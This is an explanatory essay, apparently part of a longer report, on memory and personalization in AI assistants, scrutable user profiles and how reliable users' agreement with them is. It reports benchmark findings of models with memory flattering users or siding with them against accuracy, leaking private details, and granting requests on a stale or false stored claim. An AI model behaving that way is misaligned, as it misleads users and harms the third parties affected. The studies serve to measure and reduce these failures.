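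An entry can also be right when the system saves it and wrong later. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but had since lost that status. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the entry and the agent made no mistakes. When the change happened in a conversation the products had no access to, they kept the old claim, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. If Maya's parents moved abroad and she told only her friends, nothing would prompt her assistant to revise its entry.

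A system may retrieve an older entry even when newer evidence is available. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who asks for their best time over 5 kilometers. The system returns 27:12, which the runner once stated plainly, and misses the newer 25:50, which the runner mentioned only in passing. Retrieval by similarity finds entries on the right subject, but an entry doesn't become less similar to the question when it goes out of date.

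*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 200 user histories based on real social media activity. A language model added chats, messages and calendar entries to these histories. In one test, a model answers a question after a temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, has expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a written summary it had kept up to date, and in 51.4% when it retrieved separate facts through Mem0.

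Deleting every old entry would be a poor solution because it could remove inferences that are still correct. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests and found that users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 8% were emerging and 1% were short bursts. The histories cover only 30 days and concern interests, so they don't show how quickly values change.

### Entries used in the wrong conversation

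A true and current entry can still spoil an answer. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, distinguish three ways this happens. An assistant may bring up personal details that have nothing to do with the question, return to the same few details in answer after answer, or side with the user at the expense of accuracy or fairness. Their benchmark has 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 users. These are the scores for GPT-4o mini, where higher scores mean less misuse:

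| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Repetition | Moral and social dilemmas | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 46.3 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 54.7 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 54.0 | 47.6 | 40.5 |

Across six models and four memory systems, overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower than those of the same model without memory. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a model without memory can't bring up irrelevant details about the user. The comparison also doesn't measure the benefits of memory. On a separate recall test, MEMOS answered 77.9% of questions correctly and simple retrieval answered 48.7%. The drop on dilemmas is harder to dismiss, because a model without memory could also have taken the user's side.

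Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention per word as the question. Filtering or condensing the entries before the model answered raised scores by up to 20%, but the methods that helped most also tended to reduce recall.

*PersistBench* tests 18 models for two problems caused by stored memories. In cross-domain leakage, a memory about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, stored beliefs or traits make the model agree with the user on a question that calls for an objective answer. The median model failed 53% of the leakage tests and about 97% of the sycophancy tests.

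Those rates overstate what users would normally see. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of entries and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three attempts failed. If every test were equally hard, a model that failed 22% of single attempts would fail 53% of the tests. The entries do contribute to leakage, though, since replacing them with entries from other tests cut it to between a half and a twelfth of its original rate.

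One remedy is to group the entries in the prompt under headings such as health, finance and employment, instead of listing them together. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this. When models could also add their own headings, such as family, leakage fell from about 56% by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. Failures to use helpful entries also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Inserting only entries similar to the question cut leakage further, to 24.4%, but models then failed to use helpful entries 71.3% of the time.

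Grouping entries by domain barely affected sycophancy, which stayed near 95%. It also worked less well for entries that belong to several domains. This is a particular problem for values, which by definition matter across many situations. "Family before career", for example, fits under both family and employment.

### Stored profiles and agreement with the user

Most of these tests use invented users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses two weeks of real conversations collected from 38 American students. The researchers had models condense each student's history into a memory profile, then asked for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

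| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

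The profile's contents may not be the main cause of the increase in sycophancy. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy in three of the models too. Neither kind of personal context significantly affected GPT-5.1, the newest model tested.

For political explanations, by contrast, giving the model participants' conversations made no overall difference to their ratings of how closely the explanations matched their own views. But the ratings were higher when the model had inferred their politics accurately. This experiment used the conversations themselves, not memory profiles, and covered only two models.

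Tailoring of this kind makes a wrong inference more harmful. If Maya's assistant misjudges her taste in films, she can see the suggestion is bad and ignore it. If it misjudges her politics and leaves out arguments it expects her to dislike, the answer won't look wrong to her. If it sides with her in a quarrel with her parents, they may suffer too. Even a correct inference helps her less here, because she still misses the other side.

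As with the job lists, the assistant should therefore be more confident before it acts on such an inference. If it stores the inference, it also relies on the same guess in every relevant conversation, and the errors don't average out because they all come from one entry.

### Testing and training restraint

*PersonaMem-v3* includes tests that reward a model for leaving out personal information. For example, a hotel recommendation shouldn't mention that the user once looked into cosmetic surgery. On three such tests, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% with the user's full history in its prompt and 71.0% with a written summary, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% with the full history and 69.9% with a summary. The same memory format can therefore make one model more discreet and another less so. When the user was going through a sensitive life event, Gemini exposed private information in 36.6% of its answers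 with the full history and 6.5% with the summary. Language models wrote much of the material and judged the answers, so these results don't establish how real users would react.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 participants compare pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both replies, but only one drew on the participant's stored memories. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged as much personalization as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the results don't describe everyday questions.

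They then trained a reward model, which predicts which reply a person will prefer and can supply the scores used to train an assistant. It compares the two replies on features such as length, the relevance of the memories, and whether the evidence justifies the assumptions about the user. A weighted sum of the differences gives the probability that the user prefers the reply with memory. Unwarranted personal assumptions count against a reply, but more headings and greater length have the largest positive weights, so the model also rewards presentation.

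The reward model predicted participants' choices 72.8% of the time on 291 pairs where they had a clear preference. A language model acting as judge was right 58.1% of the time, and always choosing the reply without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. Given how often participants repeated their clear choices three days later, the best possible accuracy would be about 85%.

The existing automatic judges had low accuracy and, worse, favored memory too much. They chose the reply with memory in 67% to 81% of comparisons, while participants chose it in only 45%. Training an assistant on those judgments would teach it to use memories more than people want. The new reward model might avoid this, but the researchers have not yet used it to train an assistant.

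### Keeping entries tentative, current and in context

One remedy is to require more evidence before storing a claim. To build user profiles for their benchmark, Jiang and colleagues gave each supporting action 1 point if it was deliberate, such as a like, and half a point if it was passive, such as a long watch. They counted a preference as lasting only if it had at least 20 points from deliberate actions or 50 from passive ones. One refused promotion and a few Sunday visits would fall far short. The thresholds suit social media, where users take thousands of such actions. The researchers did not test whether the thresholds improve an assistant.

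A system can also store the uncertainty along with the claim. Maya's entry might read: "March 2026, 57%: may put family before career. Based on Sunday visits. She may have disliked the city or not wanted to manage people." *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores probabilities for rival conclusions, and reports promising results on agent tasks such as working out why software isn't responding. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that records each entry's confidence and source, and leaves exploratory beliefs out of the summary it uses in every conversation.

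The effect of marking a stored entry as uncertain depends on the wording and the model. In Kwon's tests, labelling a false entry as unverified cut wrongly granted requests from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. Telling the models not to trust the entry stopped the mistakes, but they then refused to decide even when the entry was correct. When they could also consult a reliable directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time.

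Keeping old versions of an entry makes mistakes reversible. *MoM* stores one current value for each fact, plus every value it replaced and where each came from. If Maya says she now puts her career first and later explains that she was joking, the system can restore the earlier entry. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), proposes that entries also record how long they remain valid and whether other evidence conflicts with them.

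Confidence can also fall with time. In the system described in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), unused beliefs drift back toward uncertainty. As an illustration, a simple rule could move Maya's forecast halfway back to its starting value of 40% each year. A 95% forecast would then fall to 68% after one year without new evidence and 54% after two. It should move toward 40% rather than zero, because the passage of time doesn't show that she has stopped caring about her family. The right rate would depend on the claim, since a plan for a cruise expires much sooner than a value, and choosing it would require data on how often people's values change.

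The most direct test of limiting a stored inference to its context used the grouped memories of Hannoon and colleagues, and showed a modest benefit. For Maya, the assistant could store the narrower claim that she turned down one job in one city, and apply it only when she discusses relocating.

The last remedy is to recheck an entry before acting on it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that record what each conclusion depends on and check those reasons when they use it. In the main experiment, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. Those agents used software tools, and their reasons are easier to verify than a person's. Maya's assistant would have to ask her. Before declining a recruiter's offer for her, it could ask whether she still visits her parents every Sunday and whether that is why she would want to stay. It can ask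 this only if it recorded the visits as its reason when it stored the guess.

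## Recommender profiles that people can read and edit

Maya's assistant wouldn't have to ask her about every stored guess if she could look through the guesses herself. Researchers call a user profile scrutable if the person it describes can read, question and change it. Most research on scrutable profiles concerns recommender systems. These profiles usually list interests, such as painting or science fiction, and researchers can measure whether an edit changes what the system recommends next.

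### From Judy Kay's user models to plain sentences

By the early 1990s, the computer scientist Judy Kay was building profiles that people could read and edit. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes software that let people view the information a system held about them and make sure it was correct. One version coached people in using a text editor, and another recommended films. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) imagines a reader, Jane, who wants to know why her personalized newspaper predicts that she will like Flipper films. The system should be able to show her that she rated several of them highly. Kay's group therefore stored the sources of each piece of information and a record of how the system had interpreted them.

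Showing people a profile doesn't guarantee that they can use it. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes an evaluation of a teaching system called Tutor2 in which students could not effectively examine how it had adapted its pages to them. Its developers completely redesigned the explanations.

Many later recommenders represented each user as a long list of numbers, which would have meant little to the user. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, used a simpler model that a program can turn into sentences. Each tag, such as "science fiction", gets a weight equal to the user's average rating of films with that tag, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pairs of tags get weights too:

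weight of a pair = average rating of films with both tags − weight of the first tag

Suppose Maya rates three science fiction films set on Earth −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and one about space exploration 0.6. The weight for science fiction is the average of the four ratings, −0.3. The weight for science fiction combined with space exploration is 0.6 − (−0.3), or 0.9. The system can write, "You don't like science fiction unless it's about space exploration." If she comes to like the whole genre, she can set its weight to 1 instead of changing her old ratings.

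These sentences describe the same weights the system uses to choose films. Balog and colleagues contrast this with a justification, a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how the system works. In a standard test without edits, their method performed about as well as conventional recommenders that learn from many people's ratings.

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed using free text as the entire profile. The system would summarize a user's tastes in a few sentences, then choose items using only that summary. In their example, the summary wrongly includes a dislike of romantic comedies. The user edits it to say that they like the more refined ones, and *Roman Holiday* appears among the recommendations.

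People can also use free text to describe what they want but haven't done. Someone who watches reality TV every evening could write that they would rather watch documentaries, a preference that their viewing history would not show. The summary has to stay short, though, because a longer one takes more effort to check.

### The 2007 experiment in which editing did harm

The case for editable profiles assumes that people will improve their profiles by editing them. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested this with a news site called YourNews. The site built each profile from the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles a person had read, then ranked new articles by their similarity to the profile. In the editable version, readers could see these words, remove any with a click or add their own. Their edits changed the ranking immediately.

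Ten graduate students gathered articles for reports on school security and food contamination. Each student used the editable version for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other, over two sessions. In the second session, more than 90% of the articles at the top of the list were relevant when the profile was hidden, and the share was lower when it was editable. The students' reports were worse too:

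| Measure | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Articles collected that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, food contamination | 75% | 60% |
| Main events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |

The student who made the most edits removed 15 words and added one. Only 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant, compared with 94% and 100% for the two who changed nothing on the same topic. On both topics, students who made more edits tended to get worse recommendations, and removing words seemed to do more harm than adding them. This is weak evidence because each topic had only five students, and poor recommendations may have prompted some of the edits. The comparison between the two versions is more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned students to them, but ten students is a small sample.

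Ahn and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the students may have been unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones. They tended to rate the editable version more favorably, although the difference was not statistically significant. Second, the students wanted new information, but the system ranked articles by relevance and kept showing them stories they already knew. They may have removed words to make those stories rank lower, but removing "spinach" also lowers the ranking of new reports about contaminated spinach. The profile had no setting for "I've already read this", so the students couldn't make the correction they needed.

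Annika Waern had earlier found that edits typically improved poor profiles but harmed good ones. Ahn and colleagues expected immediate feedback to solve this problem, but it didn't. Their result may not apply fully to personal tastes, because the students had no particular interest in either topic, whereas Maya knows things about herself that her reading history doesn't contain.

### Whether editing the text changes the ranking

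Even a good edit to a profile is useless if the recommender doesn't respond to it. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) re-created a 2024 system by Ramos and colleagues in which one language model summarizes a person's reviews and another uses the summary to predict their ratings. The reproduction was about as accurate, with a typical error of 0.952 stars on film reviews compared with the original's 0.944.

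The researchers then changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers and had the model rate 330 films. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 stars for crime films and 0.059 stars for romances, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the system's training, which used only items that people had chosen and reviewed and so included no poor matches between a person and a film. The model could predict ratings fairly well by learning how generous each reviewer was and how well liked each film was. Editing the profile therefore mostly changed the model's estimate of the person's generosity as a reviewer. In another test, the model had to pick out a film the user had liked from a list that also contained 99 films they had never reviewed. It did no better than chance when given both titles and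 descriptions. A ranking by popularity did better, and a conventional model trained to rank films did better still.

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of edits on simulated users built from real viewing histories. Each edit added to a user's profile a sentence that asked for more or less of one kind of film. The 94 kinds were 19 genres and 75 subjects of content warnings, such as a dog dying. For each edit, the system ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the description. The score is the probability that a random film that fits ranks above a random film that doesn't, so it should rise after a request for more and fall after a request for less.

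| Ranking method | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all edits | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Language model, genres | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| Language model, content warnings | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| Language model, told which films fit | +0.130 | −0.168 |
| Similarity between profile and film description | +0.064 | +0.047 |

When a language model ranked the films, edits generally moved them in the right direction, but not far. The similarity method failed when an edit asked for less of something. Adding "does not want mystery films" to a profile makes its text more like the descriptions of mystery films, so they rise in the ranking. Telling the language model which films fitted the edit helped a lot, which suggests that it often lacked the relevant facts about them, such as whether a dog dies. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old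 by late 2026, so newer models may have more of these facts.

Different training can make edits more effective. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a system to connect profile text with concepts such as film genres. Removing a genre from a profile then clearly reduced the number of films it recommended from that genre, and adding one increased the number, though by less for some genres. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" reduced horror recommendations consistently only when the training profiles had included dislikes. Using a readable profile also made recommendations less accurate, lowering a standard ranking score by about 3% to 6% for films and 9% to 32% for music compared with the same recommenders without it.

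### How Instagram's Your Algorithm works

Instagram users can view and edit some of their inferred interests through the Your Algorithm feature. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Meta also uses on Facebook.

A language model reads a condensed record of the user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain language. The system then searches the user's history for events that support each interest. It discards any interest with fewer than three supporting events and uses the evidence to rank the rest. If the same events support two differently worded interests, the system can treat them as duplicates. After policy checks, it displays a ranked subset of the remaining interests.

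If Maya then removes "Reality TV" and adds "Painting", the system stores her edits separately from its own inferences and gives them precedence. An inferred interest may expire when its evidence fades, but her edits remain until she changes them. Without this separation, the next update could bring back "Reality TV" because she had watched it.

Requiring three events makes the displayed profile more reliable but less complete. Guo and colleagues compared the results with reference profiles written by a language model. The requirement raised the share of retained interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests retained from 46.2% to 28.7%.

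### Grounding and endorsement

Meta also asked users whether the interests it displayed for them were accurate. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the interests accurate. This figure doesn't account for interests the profile missed, and there is no baseline for how often people would accept interests that are merely popular.

The reasons for rejecting the other 11.5% show how an interest can pass one test and fail the other:

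| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Had viewed the content without being interested in it | 41% |
| Interest was only temporary | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | About 9% |

GISTBench tests grounding, which is whether a user's past activity supports an interest. Endorsement is whether the user agrees that the description is right. If Maya watches reality TV only to keep her mother company, "Reality TV" is well grounded, but she would reject it. If she wants to take up painting but has never watched a video about it, she would endorse "Painting" even though it has no grounding. CLEAR therefore accepts interests that users add, even when nothing in their history supports them.

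Neither test shows that a profile will produce good recommendations. *SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025) cites a music study in which how well people thought a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well its recommendations performed.

### What happens after an edit

An edit also has to change the feed. If Maya deletes "Reality TV" from her profile but still sees it in her feed, she has corrected the description without gaining any control over the system, and she may stop making corrections.

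When a user adds an interest, CLEAR searches for matching videos, raises them in the ranking, and reserves a few places for them near the top. Meta tested these steps by switching them off one after another for randomly chosen groups of Instagram users. It measured whether a newly added interest brought at least one matching video the same day.

| Part switched off, in order | Loss in same-day delivery |
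|---|---|
| Ranking boost for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change |
| Search for videos that match added interests | 13.7 points |
| All of the above | 33.5 points |

The individual figures depend on the order of removal, but the total shows that the edit made a substantial difference. Some interests got a match even with everything switched off, because the ordinary recommender happened to supply one. In normal operation, on average, 79.6% of the interests a user newly added brought a matching video the same day. A separate model judged 87.2% of the videos shown for added interests to be on topic.

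Removing an interest is harder because the ordinary recommender can still show similar videos. In another randomized test, Meta added a step that lowered the ranking of videos similar to those a user had rejected. Compared with the existing filter alone, this reduced the reappearance of removed interests by 11.8% on the same day and 24.0% after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so some unwanted content still got through.

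People who had added interests liked 11.55% of the videos matching those interests, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each one. Liking a video is usually more deliberate than continuing to watch it, so added interests may reflect what people want to want. However, the comparison wasn't randomized, and newly added topics may have had poorer matches. Either way, a company that judged edits only by viewing time could conclude that they made the feed worse.

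The readable profile only partly determines what users see. Guo and colleagues say it doesn't show everything the recommender has learned, and Instagram's ordinary models continue to learn from behavior. Radlinski and colleagues wanted to avoid this by making recommendations from the text alone.

### From interests to moral views

A profile of moral views could reuse much of this design. It could separate what Maya has said from what the system has inferred, show her the evidence, and let her corrections override later guesses. The "unless" sentences that Balog and colleagues used for films would suit moral views too, since many people's principles have exceptions. An entry might read, "You think grown children should look after their parents, unless the parents mistreated them."

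Grounding works less well for values. Watching three videos about painting is reasonable evidence of an interest in painting, but watching three about assisted dying doesn't show which side someone is on. Maya might watch them because she disagrees with them or is still making up her mind. A count of supporting events would show only that she pays attention to the subject.

It is also less clear what a correction to a moral view should change. If Maya adds "Painting", Meta can check that the edit worked by counting the painting videos she receives. If she corrects an entry about assisted dying, showing her more videos that support her view would prove that the edit worked, but also give her fewer chances to hear the other side. A better test might be whether the system stops relying on the old assumption in its answers. None of these studies tested edits to moral views, and SteerEval's weak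 results for requests to see less of something suggest that removing an assumption could be difficult.

Leaving moral views out of the profile wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. CLEAR, for example, checks interests for sensitivity, but a recommender could still learn to respond to signs of a person's moral views in their behavior, and the person would then have no profile entry to correct.

### Confidence is missing from the display

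These interfaces give users little help in deciding which entries to doubt. YourNews sized words by their weight in the profile, not by the probability that the reader cared about them. Balog and colleagues generated "You like" and "You don't like" sentences without showing how many ratings they were based on. CLEAR displays interests as plain labels, and Guo and colleagues don't describe any confidence indicator beside them.

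Meta may already have the data to add one. It could group the 7,261 ratings by how many events supported each interest and calculate how often users accepted the interests in each group. Suppose they accepted 75% of those with three supporting events and 95% of those with thirty. The system could then show the better-supported interests as they are and phrase the others as questions, such as "Are you interested in reality TV?" If every entry showed the overall figure of 88.5%, Maya wouldn't know which ones to check first.

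## Whether user corrections and agreement make a profile more accurate

Maya's profile doesn't necessarily become more accurate when she accepts or changes an entry. In the 2007 news experiment, readers who could edit their profiles got worse recommendations. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who developed the method of describing choices with a few named dimensions, ran a much larger test of whether people's edits help a system predict their choices. Participants also judged the resulting profiles, so we can compare how the edits affected accuracy with what participants thought of the profiles.

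### How edits enter the estimate

Each participant made 20 choices, either between two actions in a moral dilemma or between two films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements that the model would infer from it, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". The statements covered the dimensions on which the two options differed most. One group could affirm or remove each statement. Another could set each statement to any of five levels, with the model's guess already selected. The levels ran from "downplay" to "prioritize" for dilemmas and from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films. A third group saw no statements.

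The system then looks for the set of weights θ, one for each of ten dimensions, that makes this total as small as possible:

−Σ ln P(each choice, given θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term uses the Bradley-Terry model and is small when the weights make the participant's actual choices likely. The second term contains ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights, and keeps the weights small unless the choices justify larger ones. The third term grows as θ moves away from θ̄, the set of weights that the edits imply. The number μ controls how much the edits count relative to the choices, and when μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

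To calculate θ̄, the system assigns a negative number to "downplay", zero to the middle level and a positive number to "prioritize". For each dimension, it averages the numbers for the levels that the participant kept or selected, then rescales the results to match the overall size of the weights learned from choices alone. A removed statement counts as zero, which means indifference, so people who can only affirm or remove statements can't tell the system that the opposite is true.

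Suppose three of Maya's choices each favored the more traditional action by 1 point, but she had other reasons and removed the statement about tradition every time. With λ at 0.01 and the other dimensions left out, her edits would affect the forecast for her next similar choice as follows:

| Value of μ | Chance that she picks the more traditional action |
|---|---|
| 0 (edits ignored) | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
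| 2 | 63% |

### What the edits did for accuracy

The researchers predicted each choice from the same person's other 19 choices. For the group that saw no statements, using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 points on films. For the other groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without the edits.

These participants also saw two summaries of their preferences, one of which used their edits, and said which they preferred. Finally, they rated a prediction from each model. In the last two columns below, a positive number means people favored the version with their edits.

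| Group | Change in accuracy | Preference between summaries | Difference in ratings of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, select a level | +2.3 points | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, select a level | +2.6 points | +1.37 | +0.52 |

Every result except the −0.7 was statistically significant, so edits can improve a profile, including one about moral judgments. They helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more. Maya's assistant knows of only one refusal and some Sunday visits, so a correction should help most at this stage.

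People's edits were less informative than they could have been. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants who knew exactly what mattered to them but made mistakes in 10% of their responses. With the experiment's settings applied to both simulated and real edits, the simulated edits raised accuracy by 3.7 and 5.7 points on dilemmas and by 1.2 points in both film groups. Real people's edits raised it by 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points on films. The researchers suggest that real people may consistently overstate or understate some of their preferences, though the simulation included only 50 participants per group.

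### Preferring a summary that predicts no better

Film participants who affirmed or removed statements clearly preferred the summaries that used their edits, although the edits did not improve accuracy. The accuracy figures in the table use settings that the researchers tuned afterwards, mostly with a μ between 0.01 and 1 for dilemmas. The summaries that participants judged came from the live settings, which gave the edits more influence. At those settings, all four groups preferred the summaries with their edits, but only the group that affirmed or removed statements about dilemmas had a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

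One likely reason is that these summaries repeated what people had just told the system. If Maya removes a statement about action films and then sees a summary that gives action less weight, she may like it because it matches her edit. Her approval suggests that the system applied the edit, but it adds little evidence about her tastes.

The summaries may also have been right in a way that the accuracy test didn't measure. Participants said which film they would rather watch "right now", and someone who loves historical dramas may want a comedy after a long day. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. To judge how strongly agreement supports a summary's accuracy, we need to know how often people also agree with wrong descriptions.

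### The Barnum effect

People often accept vague descriptions that could apply to almost anyone, a tendency called the Barnum effect. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave students a survey, then handed them all the same profile, which he had assembled from an astrology book. According to SciTechDaily, the students rated its accuracy 4.26 out of 5 on average. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* describes a newer version in which people answered personality questions and all received the same report from a fictitious algorithm. They rated the algorithm's accuracy 6.71 on average on a scale from 1 to 9.

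Flattering content and a scientific-looking source strengthen the effect, according to *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents*. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive wording made fictitious AI predictions seem more valid, personal, reliable and useful. "You care deeply about the people close to you" is vague and flattering, and it would also seem well supported if it came from an assistant that had read months of Maya's messages.

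A user's agreement with a profile is hard to interpret even when the profile contains real information. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) measured the personalities of 33 people with both a guided chat and a standard questionnaire in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* The two sets of scores correlated only moderately, at 0.38 to 0.58 depending on the trait, and differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. Participants still rated the two profiles equally accurate. Each profile may have been partly right, but an overall rating doesn't show which one to trust where they disagree.

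### Music profiles and a baseline for agreement

A simple way to account for the Barnum effect is to have people rate other people's profiles as well as their own. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues did this with 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025). Each person rated 17 descriptions of musical taste from 1 to 7, in random order. Three language models had written 12 of them from the person's listening history, and the other five described other users. The researchers subtracted each person's median rating of those five from the ratings they gave their own profiles. People rated their own profiles higher, so they were recognizing something specific to them.

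But the ratings also depended on how the models wrote. One user gave 7 to a profile by Gemini and 4 to profiles by DeepSeek and Llama, although all three models had received the same list of tracks. Across all users, ratings differed significantly between models, but not between profiles based on a month of listening and those based on a year. Llama's profiles scored highest on average, perhaps because they often named artists and songs.

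Sguerra and colleagues then used each profile to rank 10 tracks that the person had played among 1,000 that they had not. When Gemini or Llama wrote the profiles, the ones people rated higher produced slightly better rankings, but this was not true for DeepSeek. Longer listening histories improved the rankings for Gemini and DeepSeek, partly because the test tracks came from the whole year. The volunteers all worked for Deezer, and a better recommender might have ranked tracks more accurately from the profiles they liked. Still, a company that chose profiles by how well users identified with them would not reliably get the ones that produce the best recommendations.

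### Defending moral answers they had not given

People sometimes accept descriptions that are specific and false. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

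The survey sheet was on a clipboard, with some of the statements printed on a lightly glued slip. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of those statements, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to have supported it. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two of the reversed ones.

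Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting suspicions reported only afterwards. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral views in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else.

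This phenomenon, called choice blindness, might suggest that people have no real moral attitudes, or that the rating scale did not measure them. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept either conclusion. They had chosen prominent issues that participants were likely to know about, whereas most survey researchers ask about more obscure ones. They suggest that some of the flexibility may be reasonable on such complicated questions, and a person who can argue both sides of a hard dilemma may not be confused about it.

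In Yun and colleagues' study, a student began to doubt his own answer after reading the model's. Maya could be similarly influenced if her assistant stored its guess as her own statement and later told her, "You said that family comes first". She might accept this and explain why it is true. Her explanation could sound thoughtful and still not be independent evidence that the guess was right.

### Why a correction can be stronger evidence than agreement

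Maya's yes is weak evidence if she would often agree even when the statement was false, as with the leading question about her parents. Suppose she would accept "You put family before career" 98% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false, which is close to the acceptance rate for reversed statements in the survey. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the forecast from 57% to 72%, while a no lowers it to 5%. Under these assumptions, the assistant should change its forecast much more when she corrects it than when she agrees.

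The asymmetry depends on Maya rarely rejecting true claims, which is more plausible when the claims are flattering. She might deny that she puts her career before her family even if she does, so for unflattering claims, her agreement could be stronger evidence than her denial.

Agreeing may also change what Maya wants. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like options more after choosing them, though other researchers dispute this. Hall and colleagues speculate that some reversed opinions might have lasted if the researchers had not explained the trick at the end. If the same happened with an assistant's guess, suggesting the guess could make it more accurate.

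### Ratings pulled toward a displayed prediction

A displayed prediction can also anchor a user's answer, pulling it toward the number shown. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). In the first, everyone watched the same comedy episode, and the researchers made up the rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for each viewer. People who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, while those who saw 1.5 stars rated it 2.78.

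Other viewers learned that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Their average ratings were 3.08 after the high prediction and 2.83 after the low one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had only about 30 people, so it is uncertain how much this information reduced the prediction's influence. Still, the result suggests that Maya's reply may be better evidence if her assistant presents a weak guess as tentative, which is another reason to do so.

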